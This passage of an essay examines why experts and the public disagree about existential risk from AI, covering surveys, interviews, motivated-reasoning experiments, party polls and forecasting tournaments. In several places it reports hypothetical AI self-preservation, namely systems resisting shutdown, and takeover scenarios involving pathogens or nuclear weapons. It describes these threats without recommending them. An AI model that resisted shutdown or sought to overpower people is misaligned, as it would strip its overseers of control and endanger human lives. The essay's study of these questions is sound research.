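Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance makes people skeptical, because people who worry about a subject read more about it. Safety researchers are the clearest case, since they chose their job partly out of concern and learned the vocabulary on the job. But they don't seem to explain the whole pattern. Their average of 1.29 means that none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Even if all seven knew scalable oversight well, excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below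 41%. This comparison depends on the answers of about four people, however.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has a far larger sample but the same problem. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues caution that some people may think about the subject because they are already worried. In an appendix, they also report a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These figures can't be right as they stand, because the same appendix gives a median of 5% for both groups on that question, and if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too.

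Skepticism may also keep people from learning about the arguments. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a cycle that no longer needs people. Everyone from the leading AI companies said that colleagues discussed such scenarios regularly, and that they encouraged these discussions. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One said that an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said that in academia, people who don't criticize seem not to know enough.

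If this is typical, some academics don't know the arguments because the people around them are skeptical, which is the reverse of Field's explanation. Company researchers had a different account. They said they had watched AI improve from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Some of them also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, while more skeptical interviewees pointed out that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

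Field's survey included a more direct test of whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four texts, which the survey software chose at random:

- an excerpt from an essay by Stuart Russell, which summarizes the worry about alignment;
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI;
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which gives a vivid account of the near future;
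- a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention existential risk and served as the comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

This result doesn't fit well with the theory that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments, because people who read a short version of them hardly moved. Field suggests that respondents may have been defensive or found it hard to update. That would be a different explanation from unfamiliarity, and the survey can't confirm it either. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes with an excerpt is also a weak remedy for ignorance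 of a whole field. (Other researchers have since run larger reading experiments.)

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. Anyone who discounts skeptics' views because they don't know safety research also has a reason to discount the views of concerned people who don't know how AI systems work.

### What happened when researchers heard the arguments in person

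In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates tried a longer format, talking to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates presented two arguments to each researcher and asked whether they seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

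About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the roughly 57 who hadn't heard of alignment, 30, or about half, called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, within an hour of hearing it. Researchers who had heard of alignment were somewhat more receptive, with a little under two thirds calling it valid. These figures are on the high side because they include 18 researchers, some familiar with alignment and some not, who also called the argument invalid at another point.

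Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concludes that people who have already heard of AI safety or alignment are "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic. As in Field's survey, they may have heard of it because they were sympathetic. A better predictor was whether a researcher expected that AI could ever replace people in all current jobs, which Gates describes as close to a prerequisite for concern. This expectation could also help explain the link with familiarity, since someone who thinks such AI is impossible has little reason to worry or read about it.

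Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. People new to the subject may have been more affected, but Gates found this hard to tell. Otherwise, Gates could not predict from people's backgrounds or opinions who would change their mind.

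These numbers are more favorable to the unfamiliarity theory than Field's reading test, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, so they may have given the answers they thought their interviewer wanted. Gates also had no comparison group that discussed a different topic. A "lasting effect" could mean that a researcher became either more or less convinced, and researchers who had not called the first argument valid were more likely to report one.

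### Why members of the public reject the extinction warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed it. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults on a paid survey website whether they agreed with the statement and why. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one.

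| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no emotions | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason is that other dangers, such as nuclear war or climate change, should come first. A person can believe this and still take extinction from AI seriously. The wording of the statement encouraged this answer by comparing AI with other dangers. Younger people gave it more often (43.3%) than older people (27.8%), perhaps because many such answers mentioned climate change.

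Only about ten people said that the fear came from science fiction. This counts against the idea that the public mostly dismisses the risk for that reason, though a resemblance to films may influence people who don't mention it. Slightly more people mistook the argument for a weaker one. One person doubted that AI would have a reason to take over because it has no emotions, and others thought that a program can only do what people program it to do.

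The "not yet" answers come closest to the default optimism that Bensinger described. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated the limits of current AI as reason enough not to worry, without saying why AI would stay limited or why there would be time to react later. One respondent said that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Exponential growth bias might encourage such answers, but so might a reasonable belief that society can deal with the problem when it gets closer. Not all of these people were new to the idea. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and was unimpressed that it hadn't happened 39 years later.

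Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and may make up plausible ones when someone asks. If so, refuting the reason they give wouldn't change their view. The team didn't test this by answering the objections and asking again.

### Closed-mindedness and considered rejection

The philosopher Heather Battaly defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. According to *What is Closed-Mindedness?*, it doesn't have to be deliberate and may not be the person's fault. Dogmatism is a narrower failing, an unwillingness to engage seriously with alternatives to a belief one already holds. An academic who has never looked at the case for existential risk because colleagues would laugh might be closed-minded without being dogmatic, since the academic may have no view on the subject.

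Someone who makes a considered rejection has examined the argument and can say where they think it fails, though their conclusion may still be wrong. In a survey, they and someone who rejected the argument at first hearing might both put the risk at 1%.

People may disagree about which options are relevant. Nobody has time to examine every alarming theory, and a geographer isn't closed-minded for ignoring the claim that the Earth is flat. A skeptic who puts an AI takeover in the same category will see nothing wrong with ignoring it. People who worry about AI risk will reply that enough experts take it seriously to make it worth an hour of anyone's time.

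Field's ratings can't separate the two kinds of rejection, because someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have thought hard about whether AI would resist a shutdown, and someone who knows the term may have dismissed the idea at once. Some of the written comments are more informative. One respondent objected that the reading extrapolated a trend, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. Whether or not this is a good objection, the respondent had read the text and disputed a specific step. The public's short explanations, such as "AI won't cause extinction", are harder to interpret because people could give them after long thought or none.

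Interviews are better suited to the task, because the interviewer can make sure people have heard the argument and ask them to explain their answer. The researchers who rejected Gates's arguments commonly said that developers wouldn't give a system such a harmful objective, that people or other AI systems would oversee it, or that testing would reveal problems before release. Whether or not these replies are right, they address particular steps of the argument. Field and colleagues often asked their interviewees what evidence would change their minds. In 22 of the 25 interviews, people discussed such evidence or the milestones they expected to see, such as an AI system that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. People who can name evidence that would change their minds are unlikely to be closed-minded about the question.

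However, only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. People who refuse to consider the subject are also likely to refuse an interview about it, so these studies can't measure how common such people are.

Accepting an argument at first hearing can be as hasty as rejecting it. The 30 researchers who had never heard of alignment and called Gates's first argument valid may have examined it carefully or gone along with a well-prepared interviewer. To find out, Gates would have had to also present the strongest objections and see how many of the 30 could answer them.

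## Loyalty to a group or political side

A researcher who expects colleagues to laugh at talk of an AI takeover has a reason to reject the idea whether or not it is true. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed a theory of how such social pressure affects people's beliefs about risks. The theory grew out of disputes over subjects such as climate change and gun control, but people who disagree about AI often explain each other's views in a similar way.

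### When a belief becomes a badge

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that it begins when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of group membership. This is rare. Americans take sides over climate change, for instance, but not over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections. Being wrong about the climate does a person almost no harm, because one person's votes and purchases have no real effect on it. But someone who disagrees with friends and neighbors can lose their trust, and sometimes even lose work. Each person therefore benefits from interpreting the evidence as their group does, though everyone is worse off when a whole country does this.

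Based on this theory, Kahan and colleagues expected the people who understand numbers best to disagree most, because they have as much standing to lose as anyone else and are better at finding flaws in unwelcome results. If the public disagreed because it misunderstood the science, these people should disagree least.

An ordinary person's opinion of existential risk has just as little effect on what AI companies build, so the same incentive could apply. It is less clear whether it applies to a company head or a senior researcher, because their mistakes about AI could matter a great deal, but so could losing their colleagues' respect.

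### The gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested the prediction in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They first measured people's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully, and then showed them a table of invented results. Some people saw how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. To tell whether the cream worked, they had to compare proportions. Suppose 200 patients who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of the cream's users improved, compared with 82% of the others, but the cream looks good at a glance because 200 is the biggest number.

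Other participants saw a similar table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the column headings at random, so that the ban was linked to less crime in one version and more crime in the other.

Most people (59%) got the answer wrong. With the skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no real difference. With the handgun ban, people whose side the data supported were much more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side it contradicted. The gap was 45 percentage points among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 points among those who had answered three. These gaps are estimates from a statistical model, and the 20-point difference between them had a margin of error of 16 points.

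Other researchers have mostly failed to find this wider gap among numerate people, though one team found it in Australia. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) did not find the wider gap among 746 people who judged data about immigration. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of politics at all when 1,114 Americans judged data on topics such as masks and vaccines. In *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan criticized one of the early studies that failed to find the gap, because it had a different sample size and its participants varied differently in numeracy and politics.

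Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet such objections in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They checked with one of the original researchers that their sample was representative enough, and recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as Kahan had. Each person read a table of data on one of five divisive topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the result didn't suit their politics. On gun control alone, the political gap was about 19 points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate people. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, but too few people judged that topic for the difference to be certain.

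The other half of the theory had more support. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's existing beliefs about the policy, the effect of politics fell only slightly, to 8.1 points. Such beliefs could explain the results of many classic experiments on motivated reasoning, but they don't seem to fully explain this one.

In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link in Britain, where 504 people rated nearly 5,000 news messages. The results on political topics favored the view that reflective people are less prone to motivated reasoning over the view that they are more prone to it.

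*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* questions whether Kahan's explanation of the original result involves a motive. People tend to recheck a sum when the answer surprises them, and those who are good with numbers are more likely to find the mistake. A numerate supporter of gun control who first reads the table as showing that bans raise crime might look again even if nobody's approval was at stake.

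Group loyalty therefore probably has a modest effect on how people read evidence about some divisive subjects, but technical skill is no reason to suspect someone of this bias. There are highly numerate people among both those who are skeptical of AI risk and those who are concerned about it, and this research gives neither side grounds to dismiss the other's experts as merely better at rationalizing.

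### The groups in the AI debate

AI safety researchers, many of whom belong to the effective altruism movement or receive money from it, worry most about losing control of advanced systems. They often complain that AI ethics scholars judge the technology by its current failings, and that people who want to build it faster are risking everyone's lives.

Ethics scholars study harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell, replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and neglected what companies were doing to people now. They also thought such warnings added to the hype by exaggerating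 what AI could do.

Accelerationists and industry optimists think the greater danger is going too slowly. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that letting people die when faster AI progress would have saved them is a form of murder. It also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for a long campaign against technology. It treats safety researchers and ethics scholars as a single enemy, though the two groups often criticize each other.

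Many people in the debate belong to none of these groups. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that hardly anyone fits the second description. Riley uses "AI skeptic" for critics of AI in general, not for people who rate existential risk as low. The cognitive scientists on Riley's list doubted that larger language models alone would lead to human-level AI, but many expected it to arrive by other means. The teachers feared that students would use AI to avoid thinking, which suggests they believed it worked. Newton named the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as the inspiration for the "fake" camp, yet Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause.

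### How a label changes a claim

The claim that a capable AI system might resist a shutdown is about machines, and evidence can count for or against it. Calling it a "doomer" argument also makes it about the sort of person who believes it. Listeners who agree then risk joining a group they may dislike, and those who disagree can reject the claim without saying what is wrong with it.

"Doomer" also hides large differences of opinion. It can refer to Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe, or to Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate implies that humanity will probably be fine.

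Some people choose a label for themselves. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, added "e/acc" to their names on social media as a badge of membership. They call their opponents "decels". Their opponents may call almost anyone who wants to keep building AI an accelerationist, including company heads who ask for regulation.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" as an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, ideas and roots in eugenics. This historical claim could be correct without affecting whether an AI system would resist a shutdown. The label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it.

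Advocates can also tie a warning to a group on purpose. At a national conservative conference in Washington in September 2025, one speaker described superintelligence as a false god and most of its American developers as liberal atheists. That may reach religious conservatives who would ignore a computer scientist, but if Kahan is right that opinions can become badges of group membership, it could make the warning harder for liberals to accept.

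How much labels matter is uncertain. An experiment could give people the same argument with and without the word "doomer" and ask how convincing it is. If the word lowered the ratings mainly among people who already disliked "doomers", that would be good evidence that it works by marking the argument as coming from that group.

### Do views of AI risk divide by party?

In the United States, a political party is the obvious group for a belief to signal loyalty to. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of Americans in which majorities of both parties thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In June 2025, the parties were almost equally concerned about AI overall but differed widely in how far they trusted the country to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally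 concerned about AI in daily life*. YouGov (2026) found only a small gap between the parties a year later when it asked about the speed of AI progress. But the gap was much larger in an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
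| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The last two questions are similar enough to suggest that the parties moved apart during 2026. But they came from different pollsters, and 8% of people in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 1% in YouGov's, so some of the change may come from the wording or the sample. Liberals and conservatives also appear to have moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with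 61% and 44% in 2026.

Party loyalty could explain the split. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and Republicans may be following him while Democrats react against him. But a Democrat who distrusts the administration has a reason besides party loyalty to worry more, since the administration is responsible for keeping AI under control. The polls can't show which side is resisting. Liberals may have changed their minds because of three years of evidence that conservatives ignored, or they may have adopted a new position because their friends did.

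People in the two parties agree more about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most people in both parties thought this was important. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so it is unlikely that most people in either party were opposed.

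Eichen and colleagues go further and describe Democrats and Republicans as united on regulation, which overstates the agreement. Their survey found a 12-point gap between the parties. Party had no significant effect once they took account of ideology, age, income and other characteristics, but taking account of ideology removes much of what separates a Democrat from a Republican.

### Alliances across party lines

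Politicians have also worked with their opponents on AI. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by threatening to withhold federal money from those that did. Seventeen Republican governors objected, along with state attorneys general and legislators from both parties, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing conflict within the Republican Party between populists and supporters of Silicon Valley's AI industry. Senate Republicans have also investigated AI companies over child safety.

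The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. The vote wasn't about existential risk, and many senators cared more about child safety or states' rights. Even so, the episode suggests that party loyalty doesn't yet decide what American politicians think about AI. The parties may not have settled their positions, in which case a clear signal from party leaders could still divide their voters.

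### Does the left or the right update less?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both sides are about equally rigid, or rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view to design a test they all considered fair. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and agreed on only one, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

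Participants rated the accuracy of each political statement from 0 to 100, read that research at a particular university supported it, and then rated it again. The statements came in pairs, and each person saw one from each pair. In one pair, the first statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team chose universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

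In two studies with 6,181 participants in total, more than half moved toward the evidence on every topic, while 11% to 25% moved away from it. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, compared with 17.7 and 12.8 for conservatives. People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less. In the combined data, someone one standard deviation more conservative than average (more conservative than about five people in six) moved about one point less than average. For extremism, the difference was at most about a point and a half.

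The researchers agreed on these numbers but interpreted them differently. Some could take them as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, because the difference kept appearing in that direction, while others could conclude that the two groups were practically the same. A smaller change in opinion is also not always a sign of resistance, because one sentence about a university's research may not justify a large change.

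None of the statements concerned AI. Bowes and colleagues expect larger differences on issues that one side cares about especially strongly, so the results could be different if AI becomes such an issue. For now, whether someone votes left or right is a poor predictor of how well they will listen to an argument about AI.

### Following people one trusts

Agreeing with one's group can also be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge. Few people can check for themselves whether an advanced AI system would resist a shutdown or whether a vaccine is safe. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that taking cues from people one trusts is generally a rational response to evidence, even when it leads to a false belief.

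Two people can hear the same predictions about AI and end up far apart just because they trust different experts, even if neither is protecting an identity. Suppose both put existential risk from AI at 25%, then hear one expert predict a catastrophe and another predict that there won't be one. The first person thinks the worried expert is right four times out of five and the other is no better than a coin toss. The worried expert's prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other's has a ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule the first person's estimate should rise to 57%. The second person trusts the experts the other way round, so their estimate should fall to about 8%.

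Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment, for example, the timing of party endorsements made no difference, as it should if people treat them as ordinary evidence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which Americans who trusted the government were more likely to favor regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Peers matter to forecasters too. In one long structured debate about AI risk, a strong crux (a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute) was whether respected peers would change their minds.

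Trust explains the table experiments less well. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people only what the numbers showed, so a trusted friend's opinion of gun control couldn't help them answer. People still did 8 points better when the result suited their side, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. Surveys measure such beliefs only roughly, so the beliefs may still explain part of that difference.

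Deferring to people you trust works only if they know something about the subject and formed their opinions separately. Ten friends who all took their p(doom) from the same essay provide little more evidence than one. If colleagues keep their doubts quiet for fear of ridicule, a newcomer can learn very little from their apparent agreement. This could happen just as easily at a safety institute where everyone seems worried about AI as in a university department where nobody does.

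An experiment could help separate deference from identity-protective cognition. Researchers would describe the same AI safety rule to everyone, randomly assigning each participant to see an endorsement from Trump, a leading Democrat, a nonpartisan engineering association, or nobody. Participants would say whether they supported the rule, then read a table of invented results on whether it had prevented accidents. Both explanations predict that an endorsement from a trusted party leader would increase support. If it also made people worse at reading unwelcome results, the cause could be loyalty or higher expectations of the rule. The engineers' endorsement would help distinguish the two, because it could raise expectations without giving anyone a political side to defend.

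## Overconfident forecasts among skeptics and the concerned

Anyone who relies on trusted experts for a view of AI needs some idea of how often those experts are right. The experts themselves may overestimate their accuracy, for instance by believing that nine in ten of their past predictions came true when only six in ten did. They may also give too narrow a range of likely outcomes. A forecaster can make one mistake without the other, for example by admitting to a poor record but still insisting that human-level AI will arrive between 2029 and 2031.

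Forecasts can sometimes be shown to be overconfident before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each given as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of contestants the best AI system would have beaten in a programming competition. Carlini reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that, whatever the answer turns out to be, at least half the respondents' ranges will miss it. If respondents were as accurate as they thought, about 90% of the ranges would contain the answer, so many of them must be too narrow. Respondents could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0% to 100%". Carlini saw the same pattern on every question, and thinks it affects both people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and people who think language models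 will never be useful.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 events, about five of them happen. The Brier score measures how far a single forecast was from the outcome:

**Brier score = (p − outcome)²**

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gives 5% to an event that happens scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the first person scores 0.0025 and the second still scores 0.25. Over many events, always saying 5% scores better than always saying 50% if fewer than 27.5% of the events happen.

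One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was overconfident, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, about events that don't all have the same cause. Forecasts of existential risk can't be judged this way. If AI drives humanity extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it hasn't done so by 2100, a person who said 3% will score 0.0009 and a person who said 0.4% will score 0.00002, and we will learn almost nothing from so small a difference about who had the better judgment.

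### From below 0.01% to 99.9%

In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, and thought an asteroid was more likely to do it. That year Roman Yampolskiy said AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a century. In odds, LeCun's figure is less than 1 to 9,999 and Yampolskiy's is 999 to 1. Moving a person from one to the other would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, or about 15 independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each.

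LeCun and Yampolskiy can't both be near the truth, and if the evidence supports a probability of 20%, neither is. They have access to much the same arguments, and the same evidence can't make extinction both almost impossible and almost certain. Extreme confidence is sometimes justified, since everyone should be more than 99.9% sure that the sun will rise tomorrow. But few people who study AI for a living would agree with either man's figure, and each would need a good explanation of what the others have missed.

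Some researchers do allow that others may know better. Geoffrey Hinton said in June 2024 that his own impression of the risk of an AI catastrophe was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after considering everyone else's views. Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, gave a range of 10% to 90% in July 2023. A probability already expresses uncertainty, but there is a case for saying more about that uncertainty than a single number can convey.

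### What a single probability leaves out

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and uses the example of a six-sided die. Suppose someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. They could reasonably give three different figures for the next roll:

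- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because they know of one star among six sides.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could have stars.
- **Probability** is 1/3, because a third of the sides they have seen have stars.

Lohn suggests describing AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A p(doom) of 25% could therefore come from an expert who knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is random, with a one-in-four chance of disaster, or from one who knows almost nothing and whose little evidence points three to one against disaster.

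Two people can therefore give very different probabilities while agreeing about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn shows this with figures from a 2023 debate, in which skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned at 25%.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
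| Possible concerned person | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this example, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. The reasons the real groups gave suggest to Lohn that they also disagreed about the evidence for one, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe and, as two separate questions, how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

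The formula can give absurdly overconfident results, such as a probability of 100% when someone has seen only one side of the die and it has a star. Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining percentages represent ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the method, if they represent certainty that there won't be one. Lohn concedes that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that people have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. The two extra questions would be useful even without the formula, because new evidence should move a person at 25% who knows very little much further than a person at 25% who knows a great deal.

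### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together skeptics and people concerned about AI risk. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats. Over four stages, they made forecasts on their own and then revised them in teams.

The institute paid people to be accurate and to persuade others. It couldn't wait until 2100 to hand out rewards, so for questions about the years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which people do well by correctly predicting what other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

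| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high estimates replied that it could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons and might only need to succeed once.

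Over four months, neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon be proven wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

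Making ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100 is ambiguous evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people should make both, whether or not they are biased. Overestimating how many people share one's opinion is a clearer mistake, but it is about other people rather than AI.

The tournament may also have been a poor place to change anyone's mind. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments were enough and had wanted to set up calls. A participant commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought most of the concerned had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with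 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't typical of their fields, since 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24%. This would favor the skeptics if people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and that they may have known many of those people for years.

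People could give a low estimate and still think AI was important. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

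| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad, their Brier score would be 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the experts.

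These results are also evidence about which group understood AI progress better. The experts, for instance, gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results combined would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

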